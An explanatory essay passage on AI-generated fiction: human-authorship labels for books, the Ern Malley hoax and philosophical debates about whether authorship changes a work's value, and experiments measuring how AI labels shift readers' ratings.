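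Lit Hub's mention of third-party verification could easily mislead readers, because an outside company checks only the identity of authors who are not Guild members, and nobody checks the book. The author signs an agreement that the text meets the definition, and non-members pay $10 a title. The Guild gives each title a number in a public database, limits how many new titles an author can register in a year, and can sue people who misuse the mark. The annual limit is probably a better defence against mass production than the fee. At $10 each, registering Hart's roughly 370 AI-written novels would have cost about $3,700, which is very little compared with her income.

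The Guild rejects the criticism that its mark is only an honour system. It points out that publishers don't verify authors' warranties either, but rely on authors being liable for false ones. The comparison is legally fair, but liability deters people only if they think they are likely enough to be caught. Suppose the mark would bring a dishonest writer an extra $1,000, and exposure would cost $20,000 in damages and lost sales. Cheating would then pay if the chance of exposure were below one in 20. That chance may be small, since the Guild says it knows of no truly reliable test for AI text.

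The mark is still useful because a writer has to consider a definite rule, sign a promise under a verified name and risk a lawsuit if they break it. Many people who would stay silent about using AI would hesitate to sign a false statement. Readers can reasonably take the mark as a sign that the author probably wrote the book, but it can't protect them from an author who is mistaken. If Ballard's account is true, she could have signed the agreement in good faith.

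In autumn 2026, the French publisher Éditions de l'Observatoire created its own label, "Sanctuaire", which guarantees that a book is "100 % humain". The first book to carry it was Gaspard Kœnig's *Consonno*, published on 1 October. Livres Hebdo's *Les éditions de l’Observatoire lancent « Sanctuaire »* reports that the firm had long wanted to show its attachment to purely literary creation, though the launch came in the middle of the Orélien affair. A publisher's guarantee can draw on more information than the Guild's registration website, because an editor may have worked through several drafts with the writer. But Boréal had worked with Orélien too, and vouched for him in public. A publisher also profits from such a label, and it is unclear how Éditions de l'Observatoire checks manuscripts.

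A promise of "100%" is also harder to keep than the Guild's. Read literally, it rules out even a word supplied by a grammar checker, or a joke like Jaenada's. Connell's publisher used almost the same phrase for a software estimate. A buyer who sees "100% human" on a jacket would need to know whether it refers to a detector's score, an editor's confidence or an author's promise.

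## The Ern Malley poems: whether origin changes a work's worth

A promise that a book is "100% human" is worth printing only if readers care who wrote it. The Ern Malley hoax in 1940s Australia helps to show whether they should. People wrote every line of the poems, but Malley never existed. The two men who invented him called the poems worthless, yet some readers went on admiring them.

### An afternoon's work

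In late 1943 Max Harris, the young editor of the Adelaide modernist magazine *Angry Penguins*, received two poems and a letter from a woman named Ethel Malley. She wrote that her brother Ern had died at 25 and asked whether his poems were any good, since she was "not a literary person" herself (Lamey, *The art of the hoax*). Ern had supposedly worked as a car mechanic and sold insurance. Harris asked for the rest of the poems and gave them a whole section of his next issue. He called Ern one of the "two giants of contemporary Australian poetry", according to the South Australian history site SA Memory.

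Two poets serving in the army, James McAuley and Harold Stewart, had invented both Malleys. *The Fall and Rise of Ernest Lalor Malley* (Wertheim, 2009) describes how the hoax was exposed in June 1944. A lecturer who suspected Harris of the hoax published a mock review in verse, with the first letters of the lines spelling "Max Harris hoax". Harris hired a private detective to watch Ethel's address. On 25 June a Sydney newspaper printed a statement by McAuley and Stewart. They said they disliked the decay of meaning and craftsmanship in modern poetry and had wanted to find out whether its admirers could tell it from "consciously and deliberately concocted nonsense".

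By their own account, McAuley and Stewart wrote all of Malley's poems in one afternoon. Ethel's letter took them longer. For the poems, they opened a dictionary, a Shakespeare and a book of quotations at random, picked out words and phrases, and made them into sentences. They took three lines from an American report on draining mosquito breeding grounds. Their rules, reprinted in Isolated Nation, were that the poems should have no coherent theme, only hints of one as "a bait to the reader", that their technique should be careless, and that they should imitate the fashion of Dylan Thomas and others.

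The police then prosecuted Harris for publishing indecent material, including several of Malley's poems. Their main witness was a detective who did not know what "incestuous" meant but thought it suggested something indecent. The court fined Harris £5.

The British critic Herbert Read received the magazine after the hoax was exposed and praised the poems anyway. In 1961 the American poets John Ashbery and Kenneth Koch, who knew about it, reprinted two of the poems in a magazine they edited with friends. Koch wrote that Harris had been wrong about who Malley was, but that it was hard to disagree with his judgement of the poetry. A Penguin anthology of modern Australian verse included all of Malley's poems in 1991.

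McAuley and Stewart's experiment proved less than they claimed. They tested one editor and never sent him a serious modernist's poems under another invented name for comparison. They also couldn't be sure the poems were nonsense, because two trained poets had chosen and joined the phrases, and people who try to write badly can fail. McAuley had written the first poem, "Dürer: Innsbruck, 1495", in earnest and considered it a failure. It ends with the speaker describing himself as "The black swan of trespass on alien waters", a phrase that a historian later used in the title of a book on Australian modernism.

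### If only the text matters

The exposure did not change a word of the poems, so anyone who thinks it should have changed Harris's opinion of them has to explain why. Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem through forged paintings. In 1937 a leading authority on Dutch art declared *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus*, a forgery by Han van Meegeren, to be Vermeer's masterpiece. The philosopher Denis Dutton recounts in *Artistic Crimes* that van Meegeren, like the inventors of Malley, first meant to humiliate the critics by confessing, but found forgery too profitable to stop. He confessed only after the war, when he was on trial for selling a national treasure to the enemy.

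In *What is wrong with a forgery?*, Lessing (1965) argued that van Meegeren's confession made no difference to the beauty of his forged Vermeer. He reasoned that a work's aesthetic qualities are the ones we can find by looking at it, and that nobody can see any change in the canvas after learning who painted it. He did fault the forgery for repeating, in the twentieth century, a way of painting that Vermeer had invented in the seventeenth. But he regarded this as a fact about the history of art that does not make the picture any uglier.

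The same reasoning can be used to defend Malley's poems, perhaps more fully. Van Meegeren relied on Vermeer's reputation, but Malley had no reputation, so Harris's admiration must have come from the poems themselves, with some help from their author's sad story.

The first premise is easier to doubt for poems than for paintings. According to *Ern Malley's 'Petit Testament'*, a close reading of one of the poems, the poem's opening shares an allusion with Ezra Pound's *Hugh Selwyn Mauberley*, a sequence about a poet who never existed. Before the hoax was exposed, Harris could have noticed the connection with Pound but not the joke, because he did not know that Malley was invented too. A reader needs to know the poem's origin as well as its words to see the wit.

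Some people who write about AI share Lessing's view. The forum post *LLMs and Literature* argues that a reader needs human feelings to be moved by a story, but a writer can produce a moving story without them. On this view, AI only forces us to be clearer about where the value of literature came from. *Creating a digital poet* (2026) argues more narrowly that, because trained readers could not tell its machine's poems from human ones, at least part of a poem's perceived value must come from how the text is organised. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how much of the value comes from other sources.

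### A work as something a person did

Dutton thinks Lessing has left out part of what it means to appreciate art. Suppose Smith is thrilled by a recording of Liszt's piano studies, with its dazzling speed and control. Jones then tells him that the pianist played at practice tempo and an engineer speeded up the tape. Smith's enthusiasm evaporates, although the sound is exactly the same. Dutton thinks Smith is right to be disappointed, and his argument runs roughly like this:

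1. Every work of art is the result of a performance, in the broad sense that somebody solved problems and overcame obstacles to make it.
2. To appreciate the work is partly to understand what that person achieved.
3. A false account of a work's origin can misstate the achievement.
4. People who believe such an account therefore misunderstand the work as art, even if they see or hear everything in it.

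The second premise is more plausible than it may first seem. Painters in fifteenth-century Italy had to give the Virgin a red robe and a blue cloak. Anyone can see that the colours in a picture go well together, but a viewer who knows the rule also sees how the painter solved a problem. Words of praise often imply a maker too. If what we took for a carving turns out to be driftwood, we can still call it graceful, but not witty or economical.

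The Malley affair fits this account well. Harris admired the poems' discipline and restraint. Once he learned that two men had thrown them together in an afternoon, he could no longer fairly call the writing process disciplined, though he could still praise the sound of a line. The praise from Koch and Ashbery still holds because they knew what kind of achievement they were praising.

Lessing could accept nearly all of this but say that Dutton is describing admiration for an artist rather than the beauty of the work, so part of their dispute is about how widely to use the word "aesthetic". People also enjoy old ballads without knowing who made them or how. Dutton can answer that these listeners still assume somebody composed the song, and he grants that a wrong name need not matter much. If a stanza by Keats turned out to be Shelley's, the achievement might be about the same.

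Dutton's argument also leaves more room for machines than it first appears to. He thought tape engineering might become an accepted art, with its own credits on the record sleeve. The engineer's achievement would be different in kind from the pianist's, though not necessarily inferior. He objected to passing one off as the other, which can happen even when the performer is correctly named, as when a pianist announces an improvisation and plays a piece prepared in advance.

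Recent writers on AI make a similar point about effort and process. *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* (2026) compares some texts to signatures, whose value depends partly on how someone made them. AI can now produce the text without that process. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), several writers who learned they had been reading AI imitations began to attribute the value of writing to process, intention and human experience rather than to the words on the page. They may have realised what they had valued all along, or they may have looked for a new reason to prefer human work after the old one failed. The first explanation would be more convincing if they had ever thought less of a good page because its human author wrote it easily.

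### Categories

Commenting on Dutton's paper, the philosopher Kendall Walton remarked that if God is all-powerful, making the Grand Canyon was hardly an achievement, because it was "too easy to be impressive". In "Categories of Art" (1970), Walton makes an argument about origins that challenges Lessing more directly, because it depends on the qualities people perceive in the work rather than on the effort of making it.

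Walton imagines a society that has no paintings but makes "guernicas". These are reliefs with the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica*, and they differ only in how their surfaces bulge. Some roll like hills and others are jagged. We find Picasso's picture violent and full of movement. To people who know only guernicas, it would be the perfectly flat one, and they might find it cold or lifeless. We don't notice the flatness because all paintings are flat, and they wouldn't notice the figures because all guernicas have them. The argument has four steps:

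1. The qualities a work seems to have depend on which of its features we treat as standard for its kind and which as free to vary.
2. The same object can therefore seem violent in one category and lifeless in another.
3. Some categories are correct for a work and others are not, and its history helps to settle which. It matters what the artist intended and what categories the artist's society recognised.
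4. A work's origin therefore helps to determine its aesthetic qualities, as well as our opinion of its maker.

Malley's "Culture as Exhibit" jumps from a mosquito swamp to a polka. In a dying man's last work, the jump could be a sign that his mind was failing. In a parody, it is a joke about modernists. In a surrealist collage, such jumps are standard, so the reader pays more attention to how the two images affect each other. The exposure of the hoax ruled out reading the poem as a dying man's work, and Ashbery and Koch had a taste for surrealist collage.

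The third step is the easiest to resist. Walton counts it in a category's favour if a poem is more rewarding when read in that category, but he doesn't let this decide alone, because with enough ingenuity we could invent a category that makes any dull work a masterpiece. His tests can also conflict. McAuley and Stewart intended a parody, but many readers find the poems better as surrealism, which was an established kind of writing by 1943. Walton's theory gives no clear way to choose between these categories.

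Philosophers have started to ask what category generated work belongs to. Rini (2024), in *The Artificial Sublime*, argues that AI can give us a distinct kind of aesthetic value, and that whether it can make art is the wrong question. Vlaad (2026) thinks popular AI pictures are better described as bad art than as not art. If Vlaad is right, we can judge these pictures by existing standards, and they do badly, whereas Rini's proposal suggests that some generated work needs its own standards.

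Putting a work in the wrong category can also harm human writers. Ghosal (2026), in *The Melodrama of AI Authorship*, objects that critics confuse AI writing with features of postcolonial melodrama, and calls this a cultural bias. In Walton's terms, heightened emotion may be standard in a story's tradition but look like a flaw typical of AI writing to a critic who miscategorizes the story.

### Two identical *Quixotes*

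Jorge Luis Borges's story "Pierre Menard, Author of the *Quixote*" (1939) takes this idea to its extreme. Menard, a twentieth-century French writer, sets out to write *Don Quixote* without copying it. He completes two chapters and part of a third, which match Cervantes's word for word. *The Rise and Fall of the Author* quotes the narrator's verdict that Menard's version is "almost infinitely richer".

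The narrator points out that Cervantes wrote the ordinary Spanish of his day, while Menard's is archaic and a little affected. Cervantes's description of history as the mother of truth is read as a flourish, but when Menard, who lived at the same time as the philosopher William James, writes the same words, the narrator finds a startling claim that history produces truth. Philosophers, notably Arthur Danto, have used the story to argue that a literary work must be more than a sequence of words. They reason that the two texts have the same words but differ in style and meaning, and that a single work can't be both natural and affected, so there must be two works.

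Nelson Goodman and Catherine Elgin rejected the second premise. They argued that Menard produced another copy of Cervantes's text, which was already open to the interpretations the narrator offers. The narrator, a comic figure who flatters a dead friend, may also be unreliable. He ends the story by suggesting that people read *The Imitation of Christ*, a medieval book of devotion, as if James Joyce had written it. Joyce didn't write it, so the new meaning readers find may come from what they imagine about the author rather than from the book's true origin.

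"Dürer: Innsbruck, 1495" is a real example of nearly the same thing. Its speaker has had a vision of a city, discovers that Dürer saw it first, and calls himself a "robber of dead men's dream". Wertheim discusses the theorist Jean-Jacques Lecercle, who read the poem first as genuine, then as a hoax, and finally as a genuine poem placed inside a hoax. If McAuley wrote the line about robbery in earnest, it is a young poet's worry about influence. If Malley wrote it, it is a self-taught man's disappointment, and if it is read as part of the hoax, it is practically a confession. Wertheim concludes that the poem's meaning changes with the author we attribute it to.

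This supports what Borges's narrator says about meaning, but it does not show that the exposure made the poem worse. The discovery made this poem more interesting, because readers today know all three stories and can enjoy the line in all three ways, while Harris knew only one.

### Text, credit, contact and trust

People who argue about whether the exposure "ruined" the poems are often talking about different kinds of value. One is the worth of the text, including its rhythm, images and ideas. On Lessing's view, the exposure didn't change this worth, while Walton and Borges give reasons to think it changed some of the poems' qualities, for better or worse. Whether a machine-written novel is dull is also a question about the text's worth, and readers can largely answer it before they know who wrote the novel.

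Credit is separate from the quality of the text. After June 1944 nobody could admire Malley for writing while he was dying, but people could admire McAuley and Stewart for their invention and speed. Dutton's argument is strongest when applied to credit. Someone who found a fine poem in a drawer and signed it would also deserve little credit for it.

A reader may also want contact with another person's experience. Borges discussed this in a passage that *An infinite dialogue of the imagination* connects with language models. Somebody could arrive at "Everything flows", which sums up the philosophy of Heraclitus, by keeping the first word and trying one verb after another. Borges thought the result would have no value, or even meaning, unless we conceive it as an experience Heraclitus had. He added that Heraclitus is only the "presumed subject of that experience". If a presumed person is enough,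 Nehamas's postulated author would be enough for a generated sentence too.

Many readers want a real person behind a work, not just one they imagine. *Fakes of the Future*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, recounts that Napoleon took the poems of Ossian, supposedly an ancient Celtic bard, on campaign and into exile. The Scottish poet James Macpherson had written most of them in the eighteenth century. Napoleon's pleasure was real, and the poems did put him in contact with a real person, though not the warrior he imagined. Malley's admirers were likewise in contact with two clever soldiers who despised the style they were imitating. If a model composed a poem and nobody shaped it, there may be no person behind it for readers to discover.

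*Synthetic Disenchantment* (2025), a post on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, defends people who value AI works less than human ones, calling them "anthropocentric but not misguided". It opens with a line from Stanisław Lem's *Solaris* about needing mirrors and not other worlds. A preference for human company is reasonable, and nobody has to justify preferring a friend's letter to a better-written one from a stranger. But this preference is a reason to seek out human books, not to think that a generated sentence is badly made. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) found that readers enjoy a poem differently if they believe AI wrote it, but that finding alone doesn't tell us which kind of value they miss.

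Deceiving readers can be wrong whatever the text is worth. Quadrant's *The ethics of literary hoaxes* (2008) argues that literary lies breach trust and damage culture, an awkward position for the magazine because McAuley, one of the Ern Malley hoaxers, co-founded it. Lamey disagrees in "The Hoax as Form" (2026), arguing that hoaxes on editors are not inherently unethical, can expose poor standards and can have artistic merit. *Ern Malley Poet or Hoax?*, a newspaper account from July 1944, reported that McAuley and Stewart had meant Harris no malice and had not wanted publicity.

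The hoaxers' plan to confess counts in their favour, because a hoax can expose bad judgement only if it is eventually revealed. But Harris had not agreed to be their subject, and he suffered months of ridicule. They had also lied to him about a death to win his sympathy, which made the experiment less fair and less kind.

Telling readers that a story is AI-generated does not satisfy everybody. In autumn 2026 the American journal *Dædalus* printed an AI-generated story under an invented author's name. Its guest editors told readers that the story was AI-generated and wrote that "generation is not imagination". D'Ammassa (2026) still attacked the experiment in *Galaxy-brain ass-backward literary quackery*. Readers who know that a machine wrote a story have not been deceived, but they can still find it poor or miss the presence of a person.

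### Choosing as an achievement

Herbert Read's defence of Malley suggests that writers can deserve credit without inventing every phrase. He told Harris that people who set out to fake a work of imagination must use their poetic abilities to be convincing, and may end up deceiving themselves. McAuley and Stewart found many of their phrases by chance in books such as a dictionary and Shakespeare, but they chose which ones to keep and what to put next to them.

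*Creating a digital poet* similarly argues that, because a person steered a model's poems through criticism, selection and ordering, originality lay more in curating the poems and designing the exchange. This fits Zuzana Husárová's selection of Liza Gennart's poems. In *The language of the digital air*, the scholar Colella notes that books of this kind have unusually long prefaces and explanations, which present the author as a clever prompter. These explanations are partly a claim to credit, but if they are honest they also meet Dutton's demand, because they tell readers what kind of achievement to look for.

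But selection deserves credit only when the person can tell a better passage from a worse one and the finished work shows it. A person who keeps the first poem a model produces has done very little, and one who reads fifty and keeps the longest has worked harder without showing any taste. Choosing a striking line, even with good judgment, is also a different skill from composing one, just as the engineer's skill differs from the pianist's.

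The Malley poems complicate this test because McAuley and Stewart chose phrases they thought were bad. If Ashbery was right about the result, their ear for language was better than their opinions about poetry. Harris deserves some credit too. He picked the poems for the wrong reasons, believing Malley was a real mechanic who had died, but he saw merit in them that McAuley and Stewart denied, and he republished them under Malley's name in 1961.

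## Experiments on readers: blind ratings and AI labels

Max Harris and John Ashbery both admired Ern Malley's poems, but they had different tastes and knew different things about Malley, so we can't learn from their opinions how much knowing the truth about him mattered. Experimenters can isolate the effect of what readers believe about an author by giving hundreds of people the same text, telling some that a person wrote it and others that an AI did, and comparing the ratings.

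How readers rate AI-generated text without knowing its source is a separate question from how much a label changes their rating of the same text (the label effect). Readers can prefer an AI's story to a person's and still rate it lower once they learn that an AI wrote it.

### Why a study needs false labels

Suppose readers give a correctly labelled human story 5.0 out of 7 and a correctly labelled AI story 4.7. The AI story may be worse, or readers may have liked it slightly better and then taken off half a point because of the label. Researchers can't separate these explanations if they use only true labels, because every AI text in the study then carries an AI label.

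False labels break that link. In this invented example, four groups each read one story under one label:

| | Told that a person wrote it | Told that an AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Human story | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| AI story | 5.2 | 4.7 |

The AI label lowers either story's rating by 0.5 points, while the AI story scores 0.2 points higher than the human one under either label. A researcher who had used only true labels would have seen 5.0 for the human story and 4.7 for the AI story, and concluded that the AI wrote worse.

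Many experiments present one AI text under both an AI label and a human label. This design measures how the label affects ratings of that text, but it can't show whether AI writes better or worse than people. Experiments also need a group that sees no label to show whether the AI label lowers ratings or the human label raises them.

### Readers who do not know the source

In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh published an early and much-quoted test. They had ChatGPT imitate ten poets, from Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky, and used the first poems it produced rather than picking the best. Each of 1,634 people tried to tell five real poems from five imitations, and they were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. In a second experiment, 696 people rated the AI poems higher than the real ones for qualities such as rhythm and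 beauty, but they rated poems lower when told that AI had written them.

Porter and Machery suggested that the AI poems were easier to understand, and that people unused to poetry mistook the difficulty of the human-written poems for a machine's incoherence. If so, the result is better evidence of how non-experts respond to a poem on a quick first reading than of anything about the poets.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared how experts and novices judged human and AI imitations of 50 prize-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Writers trained in American master's programmes in creative writing (MFAs) and three AI models each wrote excerpts of up to 450 words. The models first worked from detailed instructions and examples. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of each of 30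 authors. The readers were 28 people with MFA training and 516 college-educated members of the public recruited online. They saw a human and an AI excerpt side by side, without labels, and chose which was closer to the author's style and which was better written.

Chakrabarty and his co-authors report their results as odds ratios, which divide the AI excerpt's odds of winning by the human excerpt's. If the AI excerpt wins 74% of the time, its odds are 74 to 26, or about 2.85, and the human excerpt's are 26 to 74, or about 0.35. Dividing the first by the second gives roughly 8, so a ratio of 8.16 means that the AI excerpt won about three times as often as the human one, not eight times. The table shows how often readers chose the AI excerpt, with the odds ratios in brackets.

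| Readers | Prompted AI, style | Prompted AI, quality | Fine-tuned AI, style | Fine-tuned AI, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained (28) | 29% (0.16) | 27% (0.13) | 74% (8.16) | 58% (1.87) |
| General (516) | 51% (1.06) | 57% (1.82) | 80% (16.65) | 70% (5.42) |

The experts rejected the prompted AI's prose almost three times in four, while the general readers mildly preferred it. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI's prose, though the experts' preference on quality was slight. The experts had disliked the prompted excerpts partly because of their clichés, which fine-tuning reduced. Training a model on one author and generating the text cost a median of $81.

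The experts also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. On the quality of the prompted excerpts, the experts' agreement was 0.41 and the general readers' was 0.08, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The general readers' 57% is therefore a slight overall preference among people whose tastes varied widely. A *New York Times* quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite had a similar result, with 54% of about 86,000 readers choosing the AI.

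The fine-tuned model beat MFA graduates at imitating Han Kang, but that does not show it can write as well as she does. Every result of this kind depends on which human writers are used for comparison. *I, ChatGPT*, by Appel, Malecki and colleagues, compared AI-generated stories with those of 100 students who were not professional writers, and 380 readers who did not know the source found both sets equally novel and entertaining. In a harder test run by the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence, 964 people, mostly his fans, rated eight stories. Three of the four highest-rated were AI-generated, according to the newsletter post *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*.

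Other readers have preferred the human stories. Haoran Chu and a co-author gave more than 2,000 people stories by ChatGPT and by human writers, labelling half as AI-written and half as human-written. They explain in The Conversation that, in three experiments, participants generally found the human stories more absorbing whatever the label. However, the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) reports that the ChatGPT stories were nearly as good, and that the AI label lowered ratings even when a person had written the story.

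A 2026 experiment by Sears and Weisberg in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making* used the same design as the invented table. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes, with an authorship label that was sometimes false. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. Believing that a person had written the story added a further 3%, so the label made less difference than the text for these six stories. Weisberg suggested that AI prose tends to be clearer and easier to process.

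About 280 people read each story, so the experiment gives a good estimate of how much readers liked those six stories. It is much weaker evidence about human and AI fiction in general, because it included only three stories of each kind, and one better human story could have reversed the result.

Readers who see no label may also guess whether a human or a machine wrote a text. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of pictures, people who saw no labels tended to credit the works they liked to human artists, regardless of who or what had made them. If readers of fiction do the same, a person who finds a passage flat may decide that a machine wrote it and then like it even less. In 2023, the judges in Jiangsu who read Shen Yang's excerpt without knowing its source had little reason to wonder whether AI had written it, but a jury today would have good reason to wonder.

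### The same words under two labels

In March 2023, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023) reported that telling people about the use of AI had no meaningful effect on how they rated creative writing. By June 2024, the same researchers had run 16 experiments with 27,491 people, the longest series of experiments on labels. The resulting article, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, reported instead that disclosing the use of AI lowered ratings.

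Labeling writing as AI-generated lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. For a story that would otherwise score 5.0 out of 7, that is about 0.3 points. ChatGPT wrote all the samples. The researchers told some participants this and told others that the author was a poet or, in most of the experiments, "a participant in a prior study". An anonymous participant is unlikely to impress readers, so the fame of the supposed human author can't explain the penalty.

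Raj and colleagues tried many ways to shrink the penalty, which Berg called "incredibly 'sticky'". They changed the story from first person to third, and the characters from people to animals, aliens or robots. Alien characters seemed to reduce the penalty in one experiment but not in the next. Describing the AI as a tool used by a human writer did not remove it, and in one experiment giving the AI a name and a gender made it worse.

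Participants who saw the AI label also found the writing less authentic, and this statistically accounted for much of the drop in their ratings. That doesn't prove that seeing the writing as less authentic caused the drop, because someone who already likes a story less may call it inauthentic to explain why.

*How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect* (2024) found that readers rated essays and stories lower when they learned of AI assistance, especially if the AI had generated new content. Their ratings also varied more. Many prize rules are likewise stricter about composing with AI than correcting with it, but the wider spread of ratings suggests that readers differ considerably over how much AI assistance should count.

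### A worked example: thirteen or fourteen choices in a hundred

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells one trivial story, about a quarrel on a bus, in 99 styles. For *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took thirty of these versions in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the plainest one in the same thirty styles. They then showed 556 people five pairs each and asked which text in each pair fitted the style better.

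One group saw no labels, another saw true labels, and a third saw the labels swapped, so that GPT-4's version appeared as Queneau's and Queneau's as GPT-4's. The three groups chose the AI version this often:

- No labels: 55.3%
- True labels: 47.8%
- Swapped labels: 61.5%

The texts were identical throughout, so the label effect is 61.5 − 47.8, or 13.7 percentage points. These two figures would be equal if labels made no difference, and they would be 0% and 100% if everyone chose the text with the human label.

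The results can be modeled by assuming that readers pick the version labeled human in 13.7 of every 100 choices and choose as if there were no labels in the other 86.3. With true labels, the AI version would then win 55.3% of those 86.3 choices, or 47.7. With swapped labels, it would also gain the 13.7, for a total of 61.4. Both figures are within 0.1 of the actual results. A slight push on every reader would produce much the same numbers, so the match doesn't show that a minority followed the label and everybody else ignored it. Most choices would have been the same under any label, but true labels were enough to turn a modest lead for the AI version into a near tie.

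Queneau's name may have caused part of the effect, since the human label named a celebrated author and the other named a piece of software. Haverals and Martin tested this with plainer labels, such as "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and the effect was about as large, but they ran this test on language models, not people.

Haverals and Martin also gave the task to thirteen models, which were even more sensitive to labels than the human readers. Without labels, the models chose the AI version 49.4% of the time. True labels cut this to 29.8%, and swapped labels raised it to 64.1%, a difference of 34.3 points. Haverals and Martin think the models learned the bias from human writing and from people's preferences during training. A contest that uses a model to screen entries therefore has good reason to keep any declaration about AI use out of the prompt.

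### When the label seems to make no difference

In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) found no reliable penalty for crediting a story to AI. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two cheerful summer stories of about 200 words and showed each participant one of them, credited to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", to Claude, or to nobody. Average scores out of 7 were 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with none.

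This result only weakly contradicts the 6.2% penalty. Stories with the AI label scored 4% lower on average than those with the human label, but with only about 80 readers in each group, chance could easily produce or hide a gap of that size. The true difference could plausibly be anything from a penalty of about 0.6 points to a bonus of about 0.2. Todasco and Cesare acknowledge that their study was too small to detect a small effect. Stories with no author line scored lowest, possibly because a label of any kind gives readers some context for judging a story.

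The label did change how long readers thought the story had taken to write. Those who thought J. Taylor had written it guessed 148 minutes on average, and those who thought Claude had written it guessed 6. Readers who imagined more work also tended to enjoy the story more, though they may have imagined more work because they enjoyed it.

The average effect of a label can also be near zero even when readers react to it differently. Participants who disliked AI were less willing to recommend a story with the AI label, while those who were enthusiastic about AI were not. The size of the effect thus depends partly on the reader, and it could shrink or grow as opinions of AI change.

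The effect of an AI label may also depend on genre. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) gave people the same human-written stories, labelled as the work of either a human or an AI. The AI label made readers less absorbed in a story set in the present but made no significant difference for science fiction, perhaps because a machine seems a fitting narrator for a story about the future. If this finding holds up, AI-assisted writing could gain acceptance more easily at the Hoshi award than at most other prizes.

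### Readers who pay

In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) tested whether people would back their ratings of a story with money and effort. They told 654 Americans about the acclaimed short story writer Jason Brown and gave them a story, supposedly his, about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. GPT-4 had written it. Half the participants learned that ChatGPT had written the story, while the others still believed it was Brown's.

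The story stopped halfway. Participants then decided how much of a fifty-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes they would spend copying out text for it. The researchers drew a price at random and held people to their answers, so nobody could gain by exaggerating.

The AI label lowered a combined score for the story's quality by 0.28 standard deviations. If you picked one reader at random from each group, the one who believed Brown had written it would give the higher score about 58% of the time. But the two groups offered practically the same amount of money (a difference of 0.2 cents) and work, and they spent about the same time reading. Even the 37% who said they would pay more for human writing did not offer significantly less for the AI story.

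This is good evidence that what people say about AI fiction can differ from what they do. The stakes were tiny, though, and everyone had already read half the story. A reader may pay a few cents to learn whether the professor answers the student's email, whoever wrote the story, and still never choose an AI-written novel in a shop. Abel and Johnson note this limitation.

Actual sales are harder to interpret than experiments because buyers seldom know whether a book is AI-generated. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, describes a study in which Chakrabarty and other researchers ran a detector on 14,419 self-published genre novels and matched the results with Amazon sales. Books with a lot of apparently AI-generated text sold on a commercial scale and displaced other books from top positions, and none disclosed the use of AI. Detector errors affect these figures, but the results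 suggest that many people will pay for AI-generated novels when the use of AI is not disclosed.

Dibia examined 863 reviews with one to three stars, covering 78 Amazon bestsellers, and found that 4.4% raised the suspicion that AI had written the book. Among reviews of books about generative AI, 13 out of 37 did. Some reviewers had concrete evidence, such as pasted chatbot replies or an author who did not seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow or formulaic writing. The book that drew the most suspicion still averaged 4.1 stars, so many of its readers either did not notice or did not mind. The books were mainly non-fiction, and readers who want practical advice may care little about who wrote it.

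Some people want fiction specifically because AI generates it. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) discusses readers who ask chatbots for stories, and cites a Reddit post by someone who enjoys neither reading nor writing but is "extremely addicted to ai story generators". Unlike a published novel, a chatbot can tailor a story to each reader by including their name, town or favourite kind of villain. Experiments that give everyone the same finished text leave out this appeal.

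### What a rating of a short text leaves out

The texts in these experiments were short. Todasco and Cesare's stories ran to about 200 words, Chakrabarty's excerpts to at most 450, and Abel and Johnson's story to under 1,000. Texts of this length can test phrasing, tone and perhaps a small twist, but not long-range plotting, where models have had the most trouble, or whether a character is still interesting after 300 pages. AI would therefore probably do less well in blind ratings of novels. But several of the experiments used models already old by 2026, and newer ones may do better.

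A rating of a single text also can't show how similar texts are to one another. *StoryScope* (2026) compares stories by their narrative choices, such as the number of subplots, and not by their style. According to 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*, the researchers turned 10,272 human stories into prompts and gave them to five models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models' stories clustered together, well apart from the human ones. The human stories averaged 0.71 on a scale of how unusual a story's combination of features was, and the AI stories averaged 0.49.

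Experiments have mostly tested people who read one story, rather than people who read many. Suppose a model ends nine stories out of ten with a quiet reconciliation in a kitchen. A participant who reads one of them may find the ending touching and give it a 6. A contest reader who sees the same ending forty times in a week will not, and neither will someone who buys a romance every Friday. Both opinions are fair, but only the contest reader and the regular buyer are judging the story after reading many like it.

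The results also depend on who the raters were, and most were people on the internet who read a passage for a small payment. Todasco and Cesare paid $2 for a session that typically took about five minutes, and 14% of their participants could not say afterwards who was supposed to have written the story. Their answers are evidence of what casual readers enjoy, but a prize juror reads more slowly, rereads, and has to defend a choice to colleagues. Such differences between readers can reverse a preference. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, the public preferred AI writing, while MFA-trained readers strongly disliked it. That study did not test what happens when readers learn the source, so it can't be used to infer how far a label would sway a jury of experts.

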